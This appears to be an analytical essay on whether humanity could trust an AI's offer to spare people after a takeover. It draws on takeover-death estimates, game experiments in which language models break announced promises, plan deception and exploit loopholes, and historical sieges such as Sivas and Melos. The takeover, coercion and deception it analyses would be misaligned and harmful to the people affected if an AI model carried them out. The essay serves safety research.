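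Honour can also make an AI more dangerous. An AI that always did what it said would carry out its threats as well as its promises, even when it no longer gained anything by killing the people who had resisted. The best AI to surrender to would feel bound by its promises but not by its threats. People feel this difference, since they rarely complain when a threat isn't carried out, but an AI that valued consistency for its own sake might not feel it.

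### Whether human text makes honour more likely

Today's leading models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of characters who keep promises even when doing so hurts them badly, and of readers who admire them for it. A model can therefore copy honour from people who already have it, without having to evolve it. This weakens the argument that AIs won't develop honour because they didn't evolve among people who needed it.

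Human writing also describes Carthage and Merv, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue the speeches of Censorinus as well as those of his victims. Training on text therefore teaches a model how to keep promises and how to break them. Developers nearly always try to favour honesty in later training, so the text probably does make honour more likely than it would be in a random mind, or in one that had learned only by playing games and solving mathematical problems. *Honorable AI* is particularly pessimistic about minds trained only on games and mathematics. It predicts that if developers then trained them on tests of integrity, almost all those that came to look honourable would still break the promise.

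Whether the copied honour would last is harder to say. An AI may reach the point of taking over only after a great deal of further training on long tasks, where it earns rewards for results. The more of its ability comes from that training, the less its behaviour may owe to human text. The text might also pass on the limits of human honour. A faithful copy of a sixteenth-century officer would keep his word to other officers and perhaps not to the people he had colonised. (How far present models keep their own promises is a matter for experiments.)

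### Sparing people without any promise

An AI that placed no value on keeping its word might still leave people alive because it cared about them slightly. The main argument for this is that it would have to give up very little. In Redwood Research's essay on deaths from AI takeover (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone alive would delay the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. In the long run, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could reach. It would keep people alive if it cared about their survival more than it cared about that loss.

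Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made much the same case in 2023, in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He put the AI's gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people would happily spend more than that on minor causes, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expected an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, and saw many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would not care at all, but could not see a case for 90%.

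Greenblatt estimates an 85% or so chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. Only part of that 85% belongs in C, because some of it comes from the AI's own motives and some from the possibility that others, such as aliens, might offer it something to spare people. Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive would fail to save people at about 20%.

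- The AI may be impatient. If it values everything 10% less for each year of delay, a month's delay costs it about 0.9% of the total, which is nearly nine million times a billionth.
- Several AIs may be racing each other to expand, without being able to agree on a pause. An AI that stopped to protect people could then lose much of its share to the others.
- The AI may never get round to it, as people and organisations often fail to act on very cheap, very minor priorities.

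That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt then allows for AIs that care much more, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and ends up with a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. The AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to killing them, which adds about 4%. The fighting during the takeover adds about 5%. The total chance of extinction, given a takeover, is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected death toll is around half of humanity.

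Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In a comment on Soares's essay two years earlier, Greenblatt had put the chance of extinction at about a third, and later revised the estimates down. None of the figures comes from an experiment, and they are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. An AI's slight concern for people does much more to protect them from its factories than from its attempt to win, because while the AI could still lose, killing people might improve its chances by far more than a billionth.

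### Objections to slight concern

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them. It could burn the plants and animals on Earth for energy. Even if it didn't, people would freeze once it had surrounded the sun with solar collectors. People might also build a second superintelligence, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them all forever. One commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, because running them would use little energy compared with keeping the humans alive. Christiano agreed that fast growth could easily wreck the climate, but treated the energy from burning the biosphere as negligible.

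The main disagreement is over whether the AI would care about people at all. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as making it share their values completely. In the *Transcript* of an interview for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compares this to a computer that runs Microsoft's old system DOS most of the time and Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of it, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

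Even an AI that cares only slightly has to care about the right thing. One that gives a billionth of its resources to the wrong thing helps people no more than one that gives everything to it. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans, but expects it to replace actual people with an improved imitation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many other reasons for behaving that way.

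The analogy to Windows 11 is weaker if caring about people is more like a simple habit, such as not killing creatures who object to it when sparing them requires little sacrifice. Many people have this habit towards animals they know little about. An AI would need to understand people well enough to see that they didn't want to be replaced, but a superintelligent AI would surely manage that. It would also have to care about their wishes rather than its own idea of an ideal human. Neither side has shown how often training would produce such an AI.

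A reader of Redwood Research's essay objected that if developers had managed to make an AI care about real people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. The reader gave only about a 1% chance that an AI that had taken over would have learned the right sort of caring in training. The objection is a fair reason not to treat such an AI like any other, but 1% seems too low, since people often betray an employer or overthrow a government without wanting everybody dead.

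The same reader described what slight concern might look like. The AI would count each human killed as a loss of 1 and each star it could use for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000, so killing all eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. A galaxy can have a hundred billion stars. If a billionth of everything the AI could ever reach amounted to one such galaxy, the AI would kill everyone rather than accept a delay that lost it that billionth.

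An AI that set aside a fixed fraction of its wealth for people, however rich it was, would make the opposite choice. "Caring slightly" can mean either pattern, and Greenblatt's billionth is reassuring only if it means this second one. People do some of both. Someone might give 1% of their income to charity whatever they earn, yet refuse to sell their house to save a tree. It is hard to guess which pattern an AI would follow, or whether it would be consistent.

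### What the promise adds

If C is already greater than K, the AI will spare people whether or not it promised to. If C is far below K, a weak sense of honour won't be enough to make it spare them. So a promise from an AI with weak honour makes a difference only if the AI is already nearly indifferent between killing people and sparing them.

Suppose there are 100 possible AIs, and people don't know which one they face. Fifty care about people, with C far above K. Ten care less, with values of C spread evenly between zero and K, and forty don't care at all. The table shows how many would spare people after promising to, if all 100 had the same honour.

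| Honour, H | AIs that spare people |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 0.2K | 52 |
| 0.9K | 59 |
| K or more | 100 |

Honour too weak to cover K helps very little here, because few of the AIs are close to indifferent. But if honour alone is enough to cover K, every one of them would spare people. If Greenblatt is right about the size of K, an AI need only be willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep its word. The argument for slight concern therefore works equally well for slight honour, and either would be enough to save people.

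The last row is too optimistic, because honour and concern would probably go together. An AI that picked up one of them from human text is more likely to have picked up the other. If the forty AIs that don't care about people have no honour either, the promise can save people from at most ten of the 100. Impatience and competition between AIs would also defeat slight honour, as they defeat slight concern, by raising K.

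A promise could also help by making an AI's vague concern for people more specific. An AI that cared about "something like humans" might be as content with an improved imitation as with the existing ones. A promise to leave particular people alive in particular places would give it a reason to choose the existing ones. Definite terms with dates might also make it less likely to put off acting on that concern indefinitely. But the terms could lead an AI that might otherwise have spared everyone to decide that it owed nothing to people who had refused its offer, or to children born after it was made.

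## How present AI models treat their own promises

Researchers can already test whether training has given AI models anything like honour. In a useful test, a model says what it will do and then stands to gain by doing otherwise, and the researchers record what it does. Many experiments on cooperation include no promise, so they show how models treat each other but not whether a promise changes their behaviour.

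A model that breaks a promise may have been lying when it made the promise, or it may have intended to keep it and changed its plan later. The difference matters for surrender offers because a lie detector can catch only the lie. A model can also promise something it has no means of doing, which *Empty Commitments* (2026) treats as a separate failure. For example, a chatbot might agree to do something later, when it will no longer be running.

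### Lies planned in advance

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model write a private plan before communicating with the others, to distinguish lies from changes of plan. The model then announced what it would do, read the other announcements and chose its action, which did not have to match its announcement. Groups of five copies of the same model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick) played six games, each for ten rounds and with 20 repeats. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise its own outcome.

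In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but any one diner gains 3.8 points by switching to the expensive meal, whatever the others do. In this game, GPT-5.2 did something other than what it had announced 96.7% of the time. In more than nine out of ten of those cases, it had already stated in its private plan that it would.

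How often a model kept its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all of them in a game where the group's reward depended on whoever worked least, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where someone had to volunteer to take a loss for the group. Of the announcements GPT-5.2 broke in the volunteering game, it had planned to break only 4.5% when it made them.

Some broken announcements hurt no one. Groups of Llama models broke 98.4% of theirs in the restaurant game by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Honest announcements did not guarantee cooperation, either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time in the first round. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Llama seemed to believe other models' announcements, and when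 it played with four Claude models, it earned 0.02 points a round while they earned 2.62 each.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in one-shot versions of these games and found that the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had written the announcements, and few people would feel bound by a promise that someone else had made in their name. For most of the models, the written reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. In such cases, the model worked out which action would win the most points without weighing those points against its word.

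### After the last delivery

In a surrender offer, one side eventually stops needing the other. The experiment closest to this is in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, where Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out eleven-week catering contracts. The customer paid in odd weeks and the caterer delivered in even ones, so the last payment fell due after all the food had arrived. Each model was prompted to maximise its own gain and paired with a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did.

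As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the final payment. Before any breach by its partner, it complied in 83% of its turns, about the same rate as a customer who makes the first five payments and skips the sixth. It ended up about 6% better off than a program that kept to the contract. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches looked deliberate.

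As caterers, the models had less to gain from a breach, because a customer who had not received the food could stop paying. Even so, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. In one game, Claude delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the price of its ingredients, and then deliberately stopped. In terms of the keeping condition, it compared U with K and gave V little or no weight. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so the breaches were not due to difficulty.

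When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, first breaches fell sharply, to between 3% and 13% of games. The instruction about future dealings gives a model a reputation to protect, so R seems to work on AI models much as it does on conquerors. An AI that controlled the world would not be under either instruction.

Sajja and Zimmermann supplied the contracts in all 4,860 games of this part of their study, so the models were carrying out terms they had not negotiated.

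*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a game where one side has to trust the other first. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the adapted product, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing for it. The researchers asked fresh copies of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol what they would pay for an adapted product, and none offered more than $1,000.

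These buyers had not promised to pay a fair price, so they broke no promise. The AI sellers' responses to agreements that did not bind the buyer are more revealing. In an older experiment with people, 42% of sellers adapted the product without a contract and 67% did so with a contract that the buyer could ignore, so even the weak contract seems to have mattered to them. When Claude and GPT traded with each other, no seller adapted under the weak contract or a non-binding reference price, but every seller did when a contract bound the buyer. If these models are right about each other, an unenforceable promise from one of them can't be relied on in a one-off deal.

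### Last rounds, deadlines and power

In theory, players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it. Affonso tested this on 25 models in ten-round games (*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 2026). Typically, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did; if only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 5.

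Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. This may be a sign of something like honour, but Affonso could not rule out that the model had simply not applied the theory. None of the models had promised anything, but a partner who had watched Gemini for nine rounds would have had little warning that it would stop cooperating in the tenth. People would face the same difficulty with an AI that still needed them.

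Deadlines can also make models less reliable. *BazaarBench* (2026) had five models trade in a simulated second-hand market. When the prompt included sales targets and deadlines, all five tried more often to promise the same item to several buyers. Total attempts rose from 71 to 107, partly because the models also made about a third more deals.

There is much less evidence about how power affects models' behavior. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models 36 stories in which a character could obey a request, refuse it, or follow its wording while defeating its purpose, as the consul Censorinus did at Carthage. People's use of loopholes depends on whether the other person has power over them, but the models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. This is mildly reassuring, but choosing an option for a character in a story is very different from having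 power over somebody.

Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which private reasoning made models more deceptive. They could not measure the effect of private reasoning in their own repeated games because they gave every model a private plan.

### Diplomacy and simulated wars

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate and then move their armies at the same time, and nothing enforces their agreements. Meta's program Cicero played the full game in 2022, negotiating in ordinary language (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) ran eight games for each of several general-purpose models and found that the share of promises they broke ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2.

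Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people break promises in such games. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison from a simpler game of conquest with four players, secret objectives and private deals. Across 82 starting positions, people kept 65% of their agreements. A mixed group of AI models kept 70%, which was not significantly different, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 78%, significantly more than people did. Gemini's private reasoning also showed that it sent deceptive messages in 31% of its negotiations, so a player can keep most of its agreements while deceiving its partners about other things. When the researchers prompted the models to deceive more, their win rate rose from 22% to 33%, which suggests that by default they deceived less than would have helped them win.

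In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategist Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulation. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each model declared what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Actions matched declarations about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini.

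Claude's reliability depended on how far the crisis had escalated. At low levels, its actions matched its declarations 84% of the time. At middle levels, where nuclear use began, its actions went further than its declarations 70% of the time. Its rivals could therefore learn little from its record on small matters about what it would do on large ones.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of the games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2 had declared an attack of exactly that size on the same turn, and its rival could not see the declaration until both had moved. Declarations could therefore influence a rival only on later turns, which made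 them a weaker kind of promise than a surrender offer.

No model surrendered or chose even the smallest of the eight kinds of concession on the list of actions, however badly it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation hard for models to learn, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports similar behavior in a two-player war game. The losing side almost never conceded gracefully, and 28% of its late messages made threats it could not carry out.

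The more important gap for surrender offers is that even if a model had surrendered, Payne's game would have ended at once, without showing how the winner treated it. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions, and that the scenarios differed along with the deadlines, so differences between scenarios may explain some of the deadlines' effect.

### From games to a takeover

People who break promises in a game can be trustworthy elsewhere. The people in O'Neill and colleagues' study, mostly students, kept fewer of their agreements than the AI models did, but that would not be a good reason to refuse them a loan. Likewise, a model playing a ruthless leader may just be doing what such a character would do. One of Payne's two leaders had a profile describing him as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played,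 so the profile cannot explain all of its behavior.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Most of these prompts openly describe a game, so a model has no reason to think that anyone will suffer if it cheats. In a more realistic test, an AI that hoped to take over would have a strong reason to behave well, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence that it would keep its promises.

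The stakes in these experiments are tiny, but a model can gain a relatively large share of the total by breaking its promise. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 6% by withholding payment. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that sparing humanity would use less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, a self-sufficient AI would gain proportionally far less by breaking its word. Nobody has tested whether a model would break a promise for such a small share.

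The hardest limitation to overcome is that researchers usually supply the goal. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) used a prompt stating that points are the only measure of performance and that messages are "not binding commitments". A model could reasonably take this as permission to break its word. Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit and got nearly the same results, which suggests that the instruction is not the whole explanation, although the game was still about money. A misaligned AI that no longer takes instructions would act on its own goal and would not need permission. The results are a bad sign if models break promises to serve whatever goal they have, but they are weak evidence about such an AI if models do so only when their instructions seem to allow it.

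Even a solid finding about today's models may not apply to the next ones. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% to 1.5% over a few generations, while among Google's it rose from 8% to 57%. These results show no common trend to extrapolate to a far more capable system, and trained honesty might not last in such a system anyway.

### A more informative experiment

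A better experiment would give a model a long piece of ordinary work and a partner whose help it needed. The model would have its own reasons to want the work finished, as far as researchers can arrange that, and would not be told to maximise anything. To get the partner's help, it would have to promise, in its own words, to do something later. Partway through, the model would get a tool that could do the partner's job, and the partner would lose any way to punish the model. The researchers would record the model's private reasoning throughout and check for signs that it suspected it was being tested.

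They would also need a control group of models that had promised nothing, which most existing studies lack. The figures below are invented and show how often a model might treat its partner as well as the promise required.

| | Partner still needed | Partner no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model made a promise** | 95% | 60% |
| **Model made no promise** | 90% | 20% |

While the model needs its partner, the promise adds only 5 percentage points, because the model already has good reason to treat the partner well. Once it no longer needs the partner, the promise adds 40 points, which would be evidence of honour, H. The 20% of models that treat the partner well with neither a promise nor any use for it would be a sign of concern, C. A study limited to the top left cell, where the model has made a promise and still needs its partner, would show a very reliable model but provide almost no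 evidence about surrender offers.

The researchers could then make the promise gradually more demanding to keep until the model stopped keeping it, which would give a rough measure of H. They could also hand the unfinished work to a newer version of the model, or to the same model after more training on tasks that reward results, and see whether it kept the earlier version's promise. If each more capable version kept such promises less often, people would have a good reason to refuse a surrender offer from a still more capable one. A rising rate would be harder to interpret, because more capable models might also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

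## What the offer is worth and whether to accept it

Even if people knew how likely an AI was to keep its promise, they would still have to decide whether the promise was worth accepting. That depends on what survival means, how good life under the AI would be, and what chance people would give up by surrendering.

### What survival could mean

A promise that humanity will survive could cover eight billion people or a few thousand. An AI might also painlessly sterilise the whole population and let people live out their lives in comfort. The AI would have killed nobody, but the last human would die in about 120 years.

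| What the AI promises | An outcome that fits the words |
|---|---|
| Humanity will survive | A few thousand people live in one shelter |
| Nobody who surrenders will be killed | Everyone dies of old age, and nobody has children |
| People may stay in their homes | The AI's factories heat the planet until the homes are unlivable |
| Every person will live on | The AI scans people's brains, destroys their bodies and keeps computer copies |

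Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the last outcome would count as survival. Parfit argued that being destroyed and replaced by an exact copy would be about as good as ordinary survival. Many people think it would just be death. An AI that agreed with Parfit could scan everyone, store the copies without ever running them, and honestly believe that it had kept its word. A lie detector would not have revealed the problem, because the AI's promise would have been sincere.

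### Timur at Sivas

A famous story of a promise kept only literally is about the Central Asian conqueror Timur (Tamerlane). In August 1400 he besieged Sivas, an Ottoman city in what is now central Turkey, which held out for 18 days. He is said to have promised to shed no blood if the garrison surrendered, and then to have buried the soldiers alive.

Ruy González de Clavijo, a Castilian ambassador who travelled through the region a few years later, tells a version with an explicit trick. In *Timur at Erzincan*, Timur agrees to shed no blood in return for gold and silver. Once he has the money, he invites the city's leading men outside under safe conduct. He tells them he did promise not to shed their blood, so he will stifle them in pits instead.

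Other writers disagree about both the victims and the promise. In *Tamerlane or Timur the Great Amir*, the Arabic writer Ibn Arabshah says that Timur threw 3,000 soldiers into the pits after swearing not to shed their blood and to protect them, their families and their goods. If so, he broke his oath outright rather than using a loophole. In *History of Tamerlane and His Successors*, Metsobets'i, an Armenian cleric who lived through Timur's invasions, writes that Timur told the people not to be afraid, because anyone who killed them with the sword would get their swords in his own heart. He says Timur then buried 4,000 soldiers alive, although he had promised not to kill them.

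Yücel, in *Timur'un Türkiye ve Yakın-Doğu İlişkilerine Dair Genel Gözlemler (1400–1402)*, compares these accounts with others. Timur's court historians also report that he killed the 4,000 defenders. One of them adds that most were Armenians, but Yücel thinks the historian invented this to avoid saying that Timur had massacred fellow Muslims. An Armenian scribe who recorded the event the same year wrote that Timur buried alive 3,000 men who had shot arrows at him, and the quoted passage does not mention a promise.

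Timur almost certainly killed thousands of soldiers, and he very probably buried many of them alive. He probably made some sort of promise, but its wording is much less certain. Timur's army had carried Ibn Arabshah off from Damascus when he was six, so he had reason to hate Timur, and Metsobets'i got part of his information from captives. A clever trick is also the kind of detail people add when they retell a story.

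The English philosopher William Paley used the story in 1785 to explain how promises bind. He argued that Timur had to keep his promise as he knew the garrison understood it. Surrender terms could include this rule, which would deal with all four outcomes in the table above, but only if the AI cared about the rule or somebody enforced it.

Sivas was not typical of how Timur treated cities that gave in. Jackson (2024), in *Some Reflections on Timur's Invasion of Mamluk Syria*, notes that Timur rarely sacked a city that had surrendered peacefully and paid him. Damascus, which he took a few months after Sivas, was an exception. According to an Italian merchant who lived there, Timur first said that he wanted only the property of the sultan and of people who had fled. His agents listed what everyone else owned, supposedly to protect it from looters. He then demanded payment for his troops' efforts,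 complained that the coins contained too little silver, and asked for more money to cover his journey home. After the city had paid, he let his soldiers in, and they used the lists to decide whom to torture and what property to demand from them. An AI could likewise ask for a register of everyone it had promised to protect, then use it against them.

Terms can also cover some people and not their neighbours. Yücel describes how the city of Malatya, whose Ottoman governor had fled, surrendered to Timur soon after Sivas. Muslims there paid for their safety, and Timur took all the Christians captive.

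### When accepting beats resisting

A simple formula helps to compare surrender with resistance. Let r be the chance that resistance succeeds, and W the value of the free future that people would then have. Let q be the chance that the AI keeps its promise, and S the value of living under its rule if it does. If defeat and betrayal both count as zero, resisting is worth rW and accepting is worth qS. People should therefore accept if

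q > rW/S.

With r = 0.1, W = 1 and S = 0.3, resisting is worth 0.1, so people should accept only if they think the AI has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping its word. The table shows how this threshold changes with r and S.

| | S = 0.1 | S = 0.3 | S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 0.02** | 20% | 7% | 2.5% |
| **r = 0.1** | 100% | 33% | 12.5% |
| **r = 0.3** | Never accept | 100% | 37.5% |

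If resistance has a 30% chance of success and life under the AI is worth only a tenth as much as freedom, people should refuse even an AI they trust completely. If resistance is nearly hopeless and life under the AI would be good, they should accept the offer even if the AI will probably break its promise, because resisting is an even worse bet.

The value of S depends heavily on what the AI means by survival. Comfortable lives without children might be worth 0.8 to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, but almost nothing to someone who cares about the next thousand generations.

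Betrayal may not be worth zero either. People might live well for twenty years before the AI killed them, or it might make them suffer. If Y is the value of everything that happens to people when the AI breaks its promise, they should accept if

q > (rW − Y)/(S − Y),

as long as S is greater than Y. With the original numbers, some good years worth 0.05 would lower the threshold from 33% to 20%. Suffering that made Y equal to −0.1 would raise it to 50%. If the good years alone were worth more than 0.1, people should accept however little they trusted the AI.

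Defeat may be worth more than zero, because an AI might leave people alive after beating them. Greenblatt expects about half of people to survive a takeover, on average. If half of those who resisted and lost also survived, and lived as well as people who had surrendered, resisting would be worth 0.235 instead of 0.1. Surrender would then be the better choice only if the AI had more than a 78% chance of keeping its promise. The decision therefore depends on how much safer people would be if they surrendered than if they fought and lost. But Greenblatt's estimate covers takeovers of every kind, and an AI that had threatened to kill everyone who resisted might spare far fewer of them.

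### Later chances to resist

Surrender also gives up later opportunities, so r should include them. If people have only a 4% chance of beating the AI at once and S is 0.3, counting that chance alone puts the threshold at 13%. But suppose they would otherwise have an even chance of holding out until a better opportunity, which would succeed one time in eight. Then r would be about 10%, and the threshold would be back to one third.

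Shulman concluded that people could not count on surrendering to an AI and revolting later, and would have to stop a takeover much earlier. Patel had pointed out to him that the Taliban and the Vietcong beat the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from crushing the insurgents. An AI might not have such limits, and it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. It could even make people carry a device that would kill them if it detected a rebellion, an idea Shulman took from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*.

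The AI would need time to build such a system, and people might learn something useful in the meantime. A government that planned to use this time would have to hide its preparations from an AI that was very good at finding secrets. If the AI discovered the preparations, it could say that people had broken the terms.

### What being asked reveals

An AI that could take over without losing anything would not need to ask anyone to surrender. The offer might therefore be evidence that people have a better chance than they thought.

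To see how strong this evidence could be, suppose people face one of two AIs and think each equally likely. They have a 30% chance of beating the weaker one and a 1% chance of beating the stronger, so r is 15.5% before any offer. If the weaker AI would make an offer 80% of the time and the stronger one 20% of the time, an offer raises r to about 24%. With S at 0.3, the threshold rises from 52% to 81%, so the offer itself is a reason to demand much better evidence before accepting it.

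But if both AIs would make offers equally often, people can't tell from an offer which one they face. That could easily be the case, because an AI gives up almost nothing by making a promise. Even a strong AI might make an offer to avoid a month of fighting, keep some power stations intact or stop people from panicking while it finished its robots. So an offer is better evidence that people could do some damage than that they could win.

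The accounts of Sivas leave the same doubt about Timur's offer, which he could have made whether or not he was short of time. In Clavijo's version, a huge Ottoman relief army arrived on the day Timur left, which suggests that he was short of time and that the defenders should have held out. But Yücel, following other chronicles, says Timur's cavalry defeated the relief force at Kayseri before the siege. In that case no help was coming, and the offer only saved Timur an assault.

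People could ask the AI for more time and see how it reacted. An AI that expected its position to get worse would be more likely to refuse than one that could win at any time. Its reaction would be weak evidence, since a strong AI might also be in a hurry, and a weak one might bluff by agreeing to wait a day.

### Melos, 416 BC

The Athenian historian Thucydides describes how Melos, a small island state, refused to surrender to Athens, which was much stronger. Settlers from Sparta had founded Melos, but it had tried to stay out of the war between Sparta and Athens. In 416 BC Athens sent more than 3,000 soldiers and demanded that the Melians submit and pay tribute in return for keeping their land.

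Thucydides presents the talks as a dialogue, most of which he probably composed himself. The Athenians refuse to discuss justice, which they think matters only between equals. They tell the Melians that submitting would save them from the worst and that Athens would profit by not destroying them. The Melians ask to remain neutral, but the Athenians reply that their subjects would see allowing this as weakness. The Melians finally refuse to submit, trusting in the gods and in help from Sparta, and say they will not give up a freedom that has lasted 700 years.

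Sparta sent no help. The Melians twice captured part of the Athenian siege lines, but Athens sent reinforcements, and some people inside the city betrayed it. In the winter the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and later sent 500 settlers of their own. Eleven years later, when Sparta was winning the war, its commander Lysander brought the surviving Melians home.

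By the formula, the Melians probably should have accepted. Athens took tribute from well over a hundred cities and normally left their people alive, so q might have been 0.9. If r was 0.05, refusing made sense only if the Melians valued life as Athenian subjects at less than 6% of life in a free city. Some may have felt that way. Others may have greatly overestimated the chance that Sparta would come, which is easy to do when the alternative is to give up.

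Melos is weaker evidence about whether to surrender to an AI. The Athenians had two good reasons to keep their word, because they wanted tribute and their other subjects were watching. An AI that could do without human labour and had no one left to persuade might have neither reason. Someone could think the Melians were foolish to refuse Athens and still refuse the AI, because q, the chance that the promise is kept, would be much lower.

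### Promising never to surrender

Governments could decide in advance that they would never surrender to an AI, in the hope of deterring any AI from trying to make them. An AI that threatened people would reveal that it was hostile, and it might lose everything if they refused. If it would gain 10 from their surrender and lose 5 from their refusal, it should try only if it thought the chance of refusal was less than two thirds.

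Such a commitment might be worthwhile even if it deterred few attempts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI will try to take over by threats, and a free future without any attempt is worth 1. If an attempt happens and people are free to surrender, they would accept a promise with q = 0.6 and S = 0.3, which is worth 0.18. If they have bound themselves to refuse, they would get only 0.1 from resisting. The commitment therefore makes them better off if it reduces the chance of an attempt to below about 9.1%, which requires deterring only about one attempt in eleven.

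If resistance had a 1% chance of success, and q and S were both 0.9, the commitment would have to deter more than 80% of attempts, because people would be giving up a fairly good outcome to fight a war they would almost certainly lose.

These calculations assume that a deterred AI gives up on taking over. It might instead stay hidden until its robots were ready and then take over without asking for surrender, or attack at once because it knew people would never negotiate. Either could leave people worse off than a surrender offer would have.

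An AI would also have to believe the commitment. When the threat came, a government that expected to do better by surrendering would want to go back on its word. The AI's promise is hard to believe for the same reason. Automatic systems could remove the choice, but they could also start a war by mistake. As at Badajoz, the people who suffered for the refusal might not be the ones who had chosen it.

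A less drastic policy would be to refuse only offers that people could not check. This would still discourage an AI that could offer only its word, and it would give an AI that meant to keep its promise a reason to let people inspect it. But people could still die by refusing an honest AI that could not prove its honesty.

### Who is deciding

The right answer may depend on who is choosing. One person's refusal hardly changes r, so someone thinking only of their own life should compare their chances of surviving if they surrender and if they don't. A 75-year-old who expected the AI to keep its promise for ten years might lose very little if it broke it after that, so Y in the formula would be nearly as large as S. For humanity as a whole, ten years would be worth almost nothing compared with the future it could lose.

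People who each did what was best for themselves could, like countries that surrender separately, end up worse off than if they had resisted together. This gives governments a reason to organise resistance, but it isn't obvious that they may force people to take part. Hobbes thought that subjects owed obedience to a ruler only as long as he could protect them. On this view, a government that could no longer protect anyone from a pathogen would have no right to stop its citizens from saving themselves.

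A government is also responsible for people who can't choose, and its leaders may have different interests from everyone else, especially if the AI has threatened them personally. Thucydides writes that the Melian leaders did not let the Athenian envoys speak to the people, and the Athenians suspected that the leaders were afraid the people would be persuaded. The leaders may have been right that Melos should fight, but the women and children Athens later enslaved had no part in the decision.
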